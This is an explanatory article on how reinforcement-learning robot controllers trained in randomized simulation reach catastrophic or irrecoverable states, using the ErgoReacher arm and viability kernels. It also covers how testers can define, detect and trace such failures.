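# Catastrophic failure states in reinforcement-learning agents under unseen dynamics: how they arise and how to detect them

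## Randomized training and the robot arm that could not lift itself

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards. Engineers use it to train robot controllers. Because real robots are slow, expensive and easy to break, they do much of the training in a physics simulator. Friction, mass and motor strength differ a little between the simulator and the real robot, so a controller that works in simulation can fail on the robot.

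Many of these failures are mild, such as an arm that stops a centimetre short of its target. A catastrophic failure state is one that the designer has ruled the agent must never enter, or one from which the agent cannot return to its task. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) give the standard small example in *Active Domain Randomization*. They trained a simulated robot arm under varied physics and then tested it with weak joints. Gravity pulled the arm down, and the motors could not raise it again. Like most evidence on this subject, this result comes from work on simulated control tasks and small robots, and it does not establish a failure rate for larger machines.

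### Teaching an arm to reach

The arm is a simulated Poppy Ergo Jr, a small open-source robot with 3D-printed parts. In the simulated task, ErgoReacher, the arm uses four of the physical robot's six joints and has to touch a goal point with its end effector, the tip of its last link.

Researchers write such a task down as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- The states are the possible situations of the robot and its surroundings. For a reaching arm, a state would include the angle and speed of every joint and the position of the goal.
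- The actions are the commands open to the agent. Here an action is a short list of numbers between −1 and 1 that drives the joints.
- The transition function takes a state and an action and gives the next state, or the probabilities of several next states. In a simulator, the physics engine does this work.
- The reward function gives a number for each step. For reaching, a designer might use the distance from tip to goal with a minus sign, so that closer is better.
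- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Mehta and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

One attempt at the task is an episode, and an ErgoReacher episode lasts at most 100 steps. The rule that maps what the agent observes to an action is the policy, π. In this case the policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, and θ stands for all its adjustable weights. Training searches for the θ with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

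J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over everything that varies from episode to episode, such as the position of the goal. The training algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, uses a second network to estimate how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state. It then adjusts the policy's weights to favor actions with higher estimates. The weights stop changing when training ends.

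Gravity and motor strength affect J(θ) only through the transition function, and training favors whatever behavior earns high reward under that function. If one upward command always lifts the arm during training, a policy loses little reward by letting the arm hang low for a moment. The same behavior is dangerous on an arm with weaker motors, which may be unable to lift it back up.

### New physics for every episode

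Domain randomization is the usual remedy. The designer trains the policy in many slightly different simulated worlds, in the hope that the real one will look like one more variation. In its plainest form the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the dynamics parameters to vary, for instance friction, mass or the maximum torque of each motor. Torque is turning force. The symbol ξ stands for one complete list of values.
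2. Set a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. Together these limits mark out a box of possible worlds, Ξ.
3. At the start of an episode, draw each parameter at random from its range. In uniform domain randomization every value in the range is equally likely.
4. Build a simulated environment with those values and run the current policy in it for one episode.
5. Use the recorded states, actions and rewards to update the policy's weights.
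6. Go back to step 3 with a new draw.

The reward function and the discount factor stay the same. Designers usually express the ranges as multiples of a default value. The library *domain randomizer*, a companion to the code for the ErgoReacher work, stores each range as a default value with a minimum and a maximum multiplier. Some current simulators have randomization built in. The *Domain randomization* page of the Genesis simulator's documentation lists ready-made functions that set the friction and mass of every link separately in each of many parallel environments.

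Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, write the goal of this procedure as an average over ξ. With J(θ, ξ) for the expected discounted reward of the policy in the world with parameters ξ, and P(Ξ) for the distribution from which the designer draws, the objective is:

maximize over θ: E_{ξ ∼ P(Ξ)} [ J(θ, ξ) ]

Good results in common worlds can outweigh catastrophic failures in rare ones when training maximizes this average. Suppose policy A scores 100 in 95% of the worlds and 0 in the rest, while policy B scores 90 everywhere. A averages 95 and B averages 90, so training favors A, even if a score of 0 means the arm is left lying on the table. Vinitsky and colleagues note that a policy with a good average is not necessarily robust, since it may give up performance at some parameter values to gain it at others. The average also gives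 no weight to worlds outside the training range, so any competence there is a by-product.

The policy also has to work without ξ as an input. In the formulation of Vinitsky and colleagues, the action depends only on the current state, so the policy must respond to a given state in the same way whether the arm is strong or weak. A policy with a memory of past steps could in principle infer the motors' strength from how the arm responded to earlier commands.

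Designers accept these limits because the alternative is to train on the real machine. Domain randomization is mainly a tool for zero-shot transfer, which means running a policy in a new environment or on a real robot without further training there. *On Learning and Generalization in Unstructured Task Spaces* (Mehta, 2020) contrasts this with few-shot transfer, in which the designer fine-tunes the policy on a small number of episodes from the real robot. Fine-tuning needs a reward signal on the real machine, which is often hard to obtain, and running an unfinished policy there can damage the hardware.

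*Robo-PlaNet* (2019), a study of learning on the Poppy Ergo Jr, lists two effects that its simulator left out: backlash (the slack between gear teeth) and changes in acceleration as the motors heat up. No setting of friction or mass reproduces either one exactly. A designer who randomizes friction and torque hopes that a policy able to handle a wide range of simulated physics will also tolerate effects the simulator omits.

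Domain randomization has worked often enough to become standard. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, call it a dominant strategy for closing the gap between simulation and reality, and they cite successful zero-shot transfer in robot control, object manipulation and locomotion. They measure the gap as the best possible policy's expected reward on the real system minus the trained policy's. In one case they review, with M sufficiently distinct candidate simulators and episodes of H steps, the upper bound on this gap for uniform randomization grows in proportion to M³ log(MH), so doubling the number of simulators multiplies the bound by somewhat more than eight. Their own analysis assumes that the real system is one of the simulators in the family, so its guarantees don't apply if the true friction or motor strength lies outside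 that family.

Choosing the ranges is therefore the decisive step. According to Mehta and colleagues, when transfer fails, researchers tend to adjust the ranges by trial and error, with little insight into which setting caused the failure. Widening every range also has a drawback, since the amount of training a policy needs can grow steeply with the number of parameters.

### The ErgoReacher failure

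Mehta and colleagues chose ErgoReacher as a case in which nobody can tell by looking which environments are hard. They varied eight parameters, two for each of the four joints. One was the joint's maximum torque. The other, according to the paper's text, was its gain, the factor that turns a position error into motor effort. Each policy trained for one million steps in simulation.

The test used a held-out environment, meaning one whose parameter values were excluded from training. The paper describes its torque and gain as extremely low. From some states, gravity pulls the end effector down and the motors are too weak to lift it back up, so the arm stays where it fell for the rest of the episode. A row of pictures in the appendix shows one example, with the arm going from a working posture to what the caption calls a "catastrophic failure state".

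The appendix also has a table of ranges, and the numbers there are less extreme than the description:

| Row in the table | Training range (× default) | Middle of the range | Held-out value (× default) | Position of the held-out value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint damping | 0.3 to 2.0 | 1.15 | 0.2 | Just below the range |
| Joint maximum torque | 1.0 to 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | On the lower edge of the range |

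The "extremely low" torque is the simulated robot's default. It is low only relative to training, which used motors between one and four times that strength, 2.5 times on average. The test value is therefore still within the training range, at its lower end. The other parameter falls outside its training range by a tenth of its default value, or about 6% of the range's width. The test therefore extrapolates only slightly, and in only one parameter.

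The combination is much rarer than either value alone. Uniform randomization draws the eight parameters independently, while the held-out environment sets all of them low together. A million steps amount to about 10,000 full-length episodes. The chance that all eight parameters fall in the lowest tenth of their ranges in a given episode is one in a hundred million, so a training run would almost certainly contain no such episode. All eight would fall in the lower half of their ranges in only about 39 episodes.

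Training did include weak joints. A particular joint, say the one at the base that carries most of the weight, would have both of its values in the lowest tenth in about one episode out of a hundred, or 100 episodes in a run. But training almost never included an arm weak in every joint at once, in which no strong joint can make up for a weak one. A tester who compares each parameter only with its own range would miss this and rate the held-out arm as a mild departure from training.

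### Gain or damping

The paper contradicts itself about which quantity went outside its range. It is "gain" in the text of both the main part and the appendix, but "joint damping" in the table. Which one it was affects whether the explanation makes physical sense.

A simplified arm with one joint shows why. Holding its link horizontal takes a torque of m·g·l, where m is the link's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and l is the distance from the joint to the link's centre of mass. If the joint has a position controller, the most torque the controller can command is the gain times the largest position error that a command can create. The motor can deliver at most that torque or its own maximum, whichever is smaller. If this limit is below m·g·l, the motor cannot push the link steadily up through the horizontal, so a link that has dropped below stays below unless the policy swings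 it up with momentum. Cutting the gain to 0.2 of its default cuts the torque the controller can command to a fifth, so an arm that could lift itself may no longer be able to.

Damping is resistance in proportion to speed, like thick oil in a hinge, so it disappears when the joint is still. Reducing it makes an arm wobble and overshoot more, which might help to bring on a fall, but does not reduce the motor's lifting power. In the one-joint model, which is crude compared with a real chain of four joints, low gain can keep the arm from rising but low damping cannot. "Gain" is therefore probably the right word, and the table's label is probably a slip.

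Later sources do not settle which reading is correct. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2020) published the paper in the proceedings of the Conference on Robot Learning. Mehta's master's thesis, from June 2020, reprints the pictures and the table, with the same ranges and "joint damping" label, and the sentence introducing the pictures still refers to very low torque and gain. In the instructions for the released code, Mehta explains that each environment's name determines its ranges, but the ErgoReacher values are not listed there. The companion library *domain randomizer* covers seven tasks, but not ErgoReacher. Anyone who rebuilds the experiment should run it under both readings to see which produces an arm that stays down.

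### What nobody counted

The pictures show that a policy can end up in such a state, but not how often. Mehta and colleagues give no count of trapped episodes for the held-out environment or any other. The caption mentions only "an agent", without the method that trained it, so the pictures can't be used to compare training methods either.

The paper measured average performance. For each method and evaluation point, it plots the mean and one standard deviation over 25 trials, from five training seeds (independent training runs that differ only in their random numbers) with five random resets each. On the held-out arm, policies trained with uniform randomization did worse and varied more than policies trained with active domain randomization, the paper's own method, which concentrates training on worlds where the policy currently has trouble. The paper also reports that uniform training can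 make agents unlearn good behaviour in this environment, so training longer does not necessarily make the arm safer.

A mean and a standard deviation are a poor way to identify trapped arms. If 20 of the 25 trials end with the tip on the goal and five end with the arm slumped 20 centimetres away, the mean distance is 4 centimetres. A policy that stops 4 centimetres short in all 25 trials and never falls has the same mean. The standard deviation would distinguish these two cases, but an erratic policy can also produce a wide spread. Only a count of the arms that fell and stayed down would show how many were trapped, and this count would have been easy to make because the simulator records every joint angle at every step.

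In the trials on the physical robot, the researchers changed the motor torque by hand and tested five policies per method on 25 random goals each, for 125 attempts per method at each torque setting. Active domain randomization performed about as well as uniform randomization or better, with less spread. These trials are closer to deployment than the simulated ones, but the published results again cover performance and consistency without counting the attempts in which the arm sagged and could not recover.

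The 100-step limit also makes it unclear whether an arm that is still down when the episode ends is stuck permanently or needs more time. Mehta and colleagues do not report trying a different controller on the fallen arm. They attribute the failure to a lack of strength, which is plausible at such low settings, but the pictures would look the same if the motors could still lift the arm and this policy never issued the right commands.

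## Deciding which states count as catastrophic

A tester needs a rule for distinguishing an arm that is too weak to rise from one that its policy fails to lift. The tester should write this rule down before the first test run, because after seeing the results it is tempting to decide that an arm 3 centimetres off the table had "almost" recovered, or to extend the time limit until a favoured policy passes.

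The rule for classifying states as catastrophic has to specify which states the robot must never enter, which states make failure unavoidable even though nothing bad has happened yet, and whose help can count toward recovery. Viability theory, the mathematics of systems that must stay within limits, gives exact definitions for much of this.

### The failure set and the viability kernel

The failure set, F, contains the states that the designer rules out, such as contact with a person, a robot's trunk on the floor, or a motor above its rated temperature. Choosing these states requires a judgement about harm that can't be calculated, but each one should still be defined by a threshold on something that the simulator or the robot's sensors record. For example, "the tip stays below 2 centimetres for 10 seconds" is much less open to argument than "the arm collapses".

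Some states outside F lead to failure whatever the agent does. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, give the example of a fast car on a slippery surface that will hit an obstacle however hard it brakes. They call such a state irrecoverable, and k-irrecoverable if every sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state within k steps. The designer chooses only the unsafe states, and the dynamics determine which of the remaining states are irrecoverable and which are safe indefinitely.

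The set of states from which the agent can still avoid F for ever is the viability kernel. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, define it for systems in which a state and an action fix the next state. With V for the kernel and a subscript for the dynamics parameters ξ, their definition becomes:

V_ξ = { s : some policy, started in s, keeps s₁, s₂, s₃, … out of F with probability 1 }

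Here s₁, s₂, … are the states that follow s. The definition requires only that some policy succeeds, not necessarily the policy under test. Massiani and colleagues also identify critical state-action pairs, which start inside the kernel and lead out of it. A critical pair is the actual mistake, and it can occur well before any visible failure.

If random disturbances can knock a robot over from any posture, however rarely, no state meets the probability-1 standard, so the kernel is empty and the definition is useless. The tester then has to choose a tolerated failure probability and a time horizon, for instance one in a million over an eight-hour shift.

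### Trimming a grid of six states

Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, give a simple algorithm for computing the kernel. It works on a grid, a finite list of states and actions with a known next state for each pair:

1. Pair every state outside F with every action, and delete the pairs that lead straight into F.
2. List the states that still have at least one pair.
3. Delete every pair that leads to a state not on the list.
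4. Update the list. If it has become shorter, go back to step 3. If not, stop: the list is the kernel.

For example, a toy arm has six positions, from 1 (upright) to 6 (on the table), and F contains only position 6. The two actions are "lift" and "lower". The model ignores momentum. The motors are too weak to hold the arm at or below horizontal, where its weight pulls hardest.

| Position | Strong motors: lift / lower leads to | Weak motors: lift / lower leads to |
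|---|---|---|
| 1, upright | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| 2, leaning | 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 |
| 3, level | 2 / 4 | 4 / 5 |
| 4, low | 3 / 5 | 5 / 6 |
| 5, almost down | 4 / 6 | 6 / 6 |

For weak motors, the algorithm starts with ten pairs and removes them in this order:

| Pass | Pairs deleted | Positions left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 lower, 5 lift, 5 lower | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| First | 3 lower, 4 lift | 1, 2, 3 |
| Second | 3 lift | 1, 2 |
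| Third | 2 lower | 1, 2 |

The third pass leaves the list unchanged, so the kernel is {1, 2}. Positions 3, 4 and 5 are irrecoverable, even though the arm is still in the air. The only critical pair is lowering from position 2. After that, constant lifting delays contact with the table by three steps but cannot prevent it. A tester who checks only the last step before contact will therefore miss the error.

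With strong motors the algorithm deletes a single pair, lowering from position 5, and the kernel contains all five positions above the table.

For a light arm, touching the table may be harmless. Position 6 then doesn't belong in F, and what matters is whether the arm can return to a working position. A similar procedure tests this by growing a set instead of trimming one. It starts with the working positions, here 1 and 2, adds every position with an action that leads into the set, and repeats until nothing changes. If strong motors can lift the arm from 6 to 5, the set grows to include all six positions. With weak motors it never grows, so positions 3 to 6 are irrecoverable in this second sense, meaning that no sequence of actions restores the task. According to Mehta and colleagues' explanation, the ErgoReacher failure is of this kind.

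### One position, two verdicts

Position 3 is recoverable for the strong arm but not for the weak one, even though the angle is the same. Calling a state irrecoverable therefore means little unless ξ is specified, and a list of dangerous postures made in the default simulator may be wrong at the edge of the parameter range.

A change in the dynamics can also shrink the margin for error without changing the kernel. Heim and Spröwitz compared two models of a running leg, one with a straight linear spring and the other with a knee and a nonlinear response. Each model chose its leg angle before every landing and failed if the body hit the ground or reversed direction. On grids of 800 by 800 cells, the two legs had the same viable states, but the leg with the knee had many more viable actions. More of the straight-spring leg's choices were therefore fatal, but a tester who compared only the kernels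 would rate the two legs as equally safe.

In both models, almost every action that avoided immediate failure was also viable in the long run, so the trimming passes removed little. This is probably partly because each time step covers a whole stride, so most of a fall happens within a single time step. A robot arm that gets a new command many times a second can spend far longer in a state where failure is unavoidable but has not yet happened.

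The method becomes impractical for larger systems. The state of a four-joint arm includes four angles and four speeds, and dividing each into 100 cells gives 10¹⁶ states, before adding actions. According to Heim and Spröwitz, approximations for special classes of system generally reach six to ten dimensions. So for most learned policies, the kernel defines catastrophic states precisely, but testers can't compute exactly which states those are and have to use experiments to find them.

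### Trapped, badly paid or forgetful

A trapped state is one that this policy never leaves, although another policy might. To test whether a trapped state is irrecoverable, an experimenter can restore the simulator to that state, with the same ξ, and try other controllers. If any controller escapes, the state is recoverable. Even a hundred failed attempts are much weaker evidence, since the right sequence of commands may not have been tried. A physical argument can prove that the state is irrecoverable, for instance by showing that no available sequence of torques could raise the arm, even with a swing.

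The distinction between a trapped policy and an irrecoverable state determines the repair, though it hardly matters to a customer with a stuck robot. Retraining can fix a trapped policy, but an irrecoverable state calls for stronger motors, a lighter load, or a policy that always avoids that state.

Reward alone does not show whether an agent is safe or has failed catastrophically. Tan and colleagues trained neural networks to balance a pole on a simulated cart and used each network's value estimates to mark out a region of safe states. Two network designs earned average scores of 493 and 500 out of 500, but the mathematical conditions for a valid safety boundary held on only 48% of the sampled states for one design, compared with 75% for the other.

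*Catastrophic forgetting* has a similar name but happens in training, when a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. A policy that has forgotten how to lift the arm may well end up trapped more often, but the forgetting is a change in the network's weights, so it doesn't belong in a list of the robot's states.

*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) notes that not every irreversible change is a failure, since cream stirred into coffee can't be removed either. Dai therefore calls an environment recoverable if the best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every state. This definition avoids false alarms about harmless changes, but it has two weaknesses as a deployment rule. A delay of any finite length leaves the long-run average unchanged, so a robot that needs a week to free itself counts as recoverable. And if the reward function leaves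 out a vase, the agent loses no reward by smashing it. A deployment rule therefore needs a time limit on recovery and a failure set that covers any harm the reward omits.

For a small reaching arm, a written definition could look like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

- **Failure set:** any contact with a person, any motor above its rated temperature, or a force of more than 20 newtons on the table.
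- **Stuck:** the tip stays below 2 centimetres for 10 seconds while the goal is higher up.
- **Recovery test:** from the stuck state, the tester runs a full upward command on all joints, a computer search for a swinging motion, and a policy trained only to get up, for 60 seconds each. If any of them raises the arm, the state is trapped. If none does, the entry is "not recovered", and becomes "irrecoverable" only with a torque calculation to support it.
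- **Conditions:** the exact ξ, the torque limits, and no outside help.

If nobody will be available to run another controller after deployment, the designer can add "stuck for 10 seconds" to the failure set. The state then has to include a timer, because a single snapshot of the arm doesn't show how long it has been stuck.

### What it takes to undo each failure

Dai qualifies irreversibility by the agent's capability. A broken glass is beyond repair for someone who has only glue, even though physics would in principle allow the repair with enough work. The same failure can therefore be minor in a laboratory and serious in an empty warehouse at night. The definition should name whoever is expected to help:

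| Failure | Who or what can reverse it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Getting stuck | Another policy, or a person who frees the robot | Lost time, plus a call-out if no policy works |
| Falling | A stand-up policy if the motors are strong enough, otherwise people or a hoist | A delay, a dropped load, possible damage |
| Collision | The robot can back away, but nobody can undo the impact | Inspection, plus whatever broke |
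| Damage to hardware | A technician with spare parts | Parts, labour and downtime |
| Harm to people | Medical care can limit some injuries, and nobody can undo a death | No repair bill measures it |
| Breach of a cost budget | Nobody can take back what the robot has used, though an operator may raise the limit | The excess energy, wear or money |

A budget limits a running total, such as the energy a robot uses or the number of hard knocks it takes in a shift. The designer adds the total so far to the state, and F then includes every state with a total above the limit. Under an energy budget, a robot that is upright and undamaged can still be irrecoverable if it has too little of the budget left to reach its charger.

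Severity and reversibility need separate columns in the test record, because permanent damage can be trivial, as with a broken cup, and an injury that heals, such as a worker's bruise, can still be serious. One incident can also match several rows of the table. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, describes a Chinese robot that hit a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. A tester who logs only the first event would record the collision and miss the damage.

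It is easy to underestimate how much human help an agent needs, because people routinely reset robots during development. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduces PAINT, a training method in which the agent learns to recognize when it is stuck and requests a reset. In two simulated manipulation tasks, it needed 80 and 124 resets, about one for every 25,000 steps. On a real robot that takes 20 steps a second, this would mean a request about every 21 minutes. That is tolerable with a researcher in the room, but one attendant could not look after many such robots. Dai also points out that a trained policy has no access to resets in deployment, so a test in which someone resets the robot does not measure how the policy would perform there.

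### A balancing robot has no safe "off"

Cutting power is the usual emergency measure and usually works for a fixed arm, but a humanoid without power falls. According to the Machine Design trade article *Beyond the Collision*, cutting power to a 150-pound humanoid can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. "Standing, power off" is thus a critical pair, because the standing robot is inside the kernel and cutting power takes it out.

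Even a gentler stop has this problem. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures*, a page from the manual for a legged robot, explains that the stop button switches every joint to high damping. The legs then resist movement but do not respond to commands, and the manual warns that the robot may lose its posture and settle to the ground. Damping slows the robot's descent but cannot hold up its weight.

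Standards bodies are still working on this. ISO's draft *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO/CD 25785-1), now in committee consultation, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". According to the proposal for it, published in BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a new standard is necessary because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving about, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the European adoption project to January 2026.

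*Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reported in September on the first international standard for walking robots, which includes tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot could pass such tests and still have no safe response to a loss of power.

Some manufacturers now give the robot a posture to retreat to. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Agility Robotics' Digit 5, a humanoid that watches for people and responds by moving away, standing still or sitting down. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues more generally in *Physical AI Safety* that automation teams must define approved exit states for autonomous robots. For a balancing robot, the definition should also give the range of ξ in which the robot can reach its exit state. Sitting down under control takes leg strength, so a robot with weak motors or a heavy load may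 be unable to do so safely.

### Three hard cases

Whether a fall belongs in the failure set depends on the robot. In *FRASA*, Gaspard, Duclusaud and colleagues (2024) trained a policy that gets a 70-centimetre, 7.5-kilogram humanoid up from its back or its front, and tested it on the real machine. On a soccer field, this robot can recover from lying down and loses some time. The same posture may belong in the failure set for a heavy robot on a factory floor, because of what it could land on. Making a robot durable enough to survive falls also means overengineering it for an event that should rarely happen, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Airbags could protect humanoid robots from catastrophic falls*.

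A fall can also be called recoverable only under the physics in which someone has tested the stand-up policy. Gaspard and colleagues randomized floor friction between 0.25 and 1.5 and trunk mass by up to 20% either way. They varied the battery between 13.8 and 16.8 volts around a default of 15, and scaled the motors' gain and maximum torque with it. If that scaling is proportional, motor strength ranged from 92% to 112% of normal. A robot with half its normal motor strength is far outside this range and might be unable to get up from the same fall.

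Training episodes also ended when the robot was upside down or its trunk was rotating violently, states that Gaspard and colleagues class as "unsafe or irreversible". This rule saves time in training, but in a test it would prevent the tester from seeing whether the robot would have got up. The tester should therefore let the simulation continue after a fall.

A car braking from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. At 20 metres a second, it needs 29 metres on dry asphalt (μ of about 0.7) and 204 metres on ice (about 0.1). With a wall 50 metres ahead and no room to steer, the car is inside the kernel on asphalt but irrecoverable on ice, where it would hit the wall at about 17 metres a second. If the car can steer around the wall, its state on ice may be recoverable, so the definition has to list the available actions.

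The kernel for ice can also include states that are unsafe for a driver who doesn't know the road is icy, because V_ξ contains every state from which some policy succeeds, including a policy tailored to that ξ. A driver who can't tell ice from wet asphalt must choose a speed that is safe on both, which here means less than 10 metres a second. Similarly, a policy that receives no information about friction needs actions that keep it inside the kernel for every ξ it may face.

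**A puck that slid out of reach.** The robot is undamaged and can move freely, but it can no longer complete the task. A puck that leaves the gripper at 1 metre a second slides 17 centimetres on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3 and 51 centimetres on one with a coefficient of 0.1. If the edge of the arm's reach is 30 centimetres away, the puck stays within reach on the first surface but slides beyond it on the second. If the arm cannot overtake the puck, the failure is irrecoverable from the moment of release, before the puck crosses the edge. In some games the target is out of reach, so the rule should be "out of reach and off the target". Otherwise, every success in those games would count as a failure.

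### Finding the point of no return in recorded data

A recorded episode may contain thousands of states, and checking each one for recoverability takes a person's time or many extra simulations. Xie and colleagues reduce the work with a binary search. They call a state reversible if it is connected to the states in which episodes begin, so that the agent can get back without help. Two properties follow:

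- Every state after an irreversible state is also irreversible. If the agent could get back from a later state, it could have got back from the earlier one by way of the later one.
- Every state before a reversible state is also reversible, for the same reason.

An episode therefore splits into a reversible part followed by an irreversible part, which may be empty. A binary search can find the boundary, starting with the middle state. If that state is reversible, the boundary lies later, and if not, it lies at that state or earlier. The search then repeats this on the remaining stretch. For example, if an arm passes the point of no return at step 58 of 100, the search checks steps 50, 75, 63, 57, 60, 59 and 58, and these seven checks are enough to label the whole episode.

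In a simulated maze with trenches the agent could not climb out of, Xie and colleagues needed an average of 3,260 labels for 200,000 visited states. For a simulated running cheetah, where being flipped on its back counted as irreversible, they needed about 8,700 labels, while a comparison method used 3 million.

The search is valid only if nobody helps the agent during the episode and the dynamics stay constant. If an overheated motor cools down mid-episode, an arm that could not rise at step 60 may be able to at step 90, and the two-part split no longer holds. A tester who changes ξ within an episode has to label each stretch of constant dynamics separately.

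The method does not work for the failure set F either. A robot arm can strike a person and then return to its task, and Massiani and colleagues explicitly allow for trajectories that pass through F and then return to the kernel. A binary search could miss the only serious event in such an episode. Testers should check at every step whether the state is in F, which takes little computation in a simulator because F is defined by thresholds on recorded quantities.

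The labels are also only as accurate as the test of whether the agent can recover from a given state. In the cheetah task, the test was a fixed rule about posture, which would mislabel any cheetah able to right itself. Using a recovery controller instead will also produce some wrong labels, since the controller may fail when started at step 55 but succeed at step 60. A few extra checks on either side of the boundary will reveal such errors, and any success after a supposed point of no return means the boundary is wrong.

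## Tracing how a trained policy reaches a state it cannot leave

A recording can show the step after which an arm could no longer recover, but the right repair depends on why the policy brought it to that point. Several causes are possible, and a single failure can have more than one. A tester can check for most of them in a simulator by changing one thing at a time: the controller, the information it receives, or the episode length.

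### A small loss of gain, a large loss of safe states

New dynamics can shrink the viability kernel, making failure unavoidable from a posture that was harmless in training. This can happen suddenly, as a one-joint version of the ErgoReacher arm with illustrative numbers shows.

The link has a mass of 0.3 kg, and its centre of mass is 0.15 m from the joint. At an angle θ from upright, gravity's torque in newton-metres (N·m) is:

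m·g·l·sin θ = 0.3 × 9.81 × 0.15 × sin θ = 0.441 sin θ

Gravity's torque on the link peaks at 0.441 N·m when the link is horizontal, and the motor can deliver at most 0.5 N·m. The default gain is 2.0 N·m per radian, and the policy can command a position error of at most 1 radian (57 degrees). As before, the torque available for lifting is the smaller of the motor limit and the gain times this maximum error. The table uses ErgoReacher's training range and test value, assuming that both refer to gain.

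| Gain (× default) | Gain × 1 radian (N·m) | Torque available (N·m) | Angles at which gravity is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, training maximum | 4.0 | 0.5 | None |
| 1.0, default | 2.0 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.3, training minimum | 0.6 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.2, held-out test | 0.4 | 0.4 | 65° to 115° |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 27° to 153° |

The available torque is the same throughout the training range because the motor limit is always the smaller number. The training data therefore contain no evidence that a lower gain will eventually reduce lifting power. The arm loses the ability to lift itself from every angle at about 0.22 times the default gain, which is between the training minimum and the test value.

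In the test, an arm at rest just over 65 degrees from upright falls even under a full upward command. Whether it can get back up depends on what is underneath. If a table stops it at the horizontal, the state is irrecoverable, because gravity's torque of 0.441 N·m exceeds the available 0.4 N·m and the arm can't move to build up a swing.

If the arm can drop past the table's edge and hang straight down, it can gather speed on the way back up. Under a full upward command from there, the motor does 0.80 joules of work by the time the arm is 65 degrees from upright, and lifting the arm that far takes only 0.63 joules. With little friction, momentum carries the arm through the angles where the motor is too weak, and it reaches the top. Two arms with the same motor and gain can therefore differ in whether they get stuck, depending on how far they can fall.

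The clearest symptom of a shrunken kernel is a state that keeps getting worse while the motors are at their limit. *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel* (2018) describes a version of this in a hopping robot modelled as a point mass on a springy leg. Below a certain hopping height, every available action leads to a lower hop, until the robot falls. In extreme cases the kernel excludes even the starting state. Mehta and colleagues varied the engine strength of a simulated lunar lander, which is 13 by default, and at first included values as low as 6. Below about 8 the task was almost impossible because the lander always hit the ground too fast.

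A robot running its motors near their limits also has less torque left to correct a disturbance. *Push the Limit* (2026) tested a sprinting humanoid in simulation with 50 pushes in each condition. At 5.5 metres a second it recovered from every push. At 6.5 metres a second, close to the motors' torque limits, it recovered from 56% of backward pushes and 72% of sideways ones. These figures are for one policy, and another might recover more often.

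### Commands tuned to the old response

A policy can also get stuck in a state from which recovery is still possible, because its commands no longer have the effect they had in training. Suppose the one-joint policy always commands an error of 0.75 radians when the arm is low. At the lowest training gain this produces 0.45 N·m, just enough to lift the arm from any angle, so the policy works in every training world. At 0.2 times the default gain, the same command produces only 0.3 N·m. An arm hanging off the table's edge then comes to rest about 43 degrees from straight down and stays there. The state is still recoverable, because a full command would swing the arm upright.

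In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues trained a policy for a 19 kg two-legged robot on payloads of up to 3 kg, then loaded the robot with 15 kg. In a second simulator, the robot collapsed backward soon after the start, and the policy completed 3% of its ten-second test segments without failing. The motors were strong enough to hold up the load, although the paper says that this policy "lacks the torque capacity" to do so. A policy adapted to the load succeeded in 97% of segments on the same simulated robot, with slightly lower joint torques on average (28 N·m against 31). On the real robot, the original policy failed every trial, while the adapted one succeeded in four out of five.

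Comparing policies in this way puts an upper limit on how many failures are physically unavoidable. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (You, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on a simulated four-legged robot with two of its twelve motors weakened to between zero and half of their normal torque. A standard network trained on healthy motors stayed upright in 69% of episodes. The same network trained with weak motors reached 88%, and a network designed around the robot's body structure reached 94%. So at most 6% of episodes were unsurvivable, and at least 25 percentage points of the first policy's 31% fall rate were avoidable. Training with weak motors also increased the standard network's error in following speed commands by more than half.

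A tester can look for this cause by correcting a trained policy's commands without retraining it. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen policy a small added controller that learns such corrections while the robot runs. The corrections raised the average score of a simulated cheetah with weakened motors from 3,612 to 7,239, so much of the loss came from unsuitable commands. The experiment measured reward, not falls, so it doesn't show how many trapped robots the corrections would free.

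The reverse experiment leaves the commands unchanged and corrects how the robot responds to them. In *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026), Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues reprogrammed the joint controllers of a real seven-joint arm to respond like the simulator's idealized motors. The arm's tip was on average 37 mm from its simulated path with the factory controllers and 2.6 mm with the new ones.

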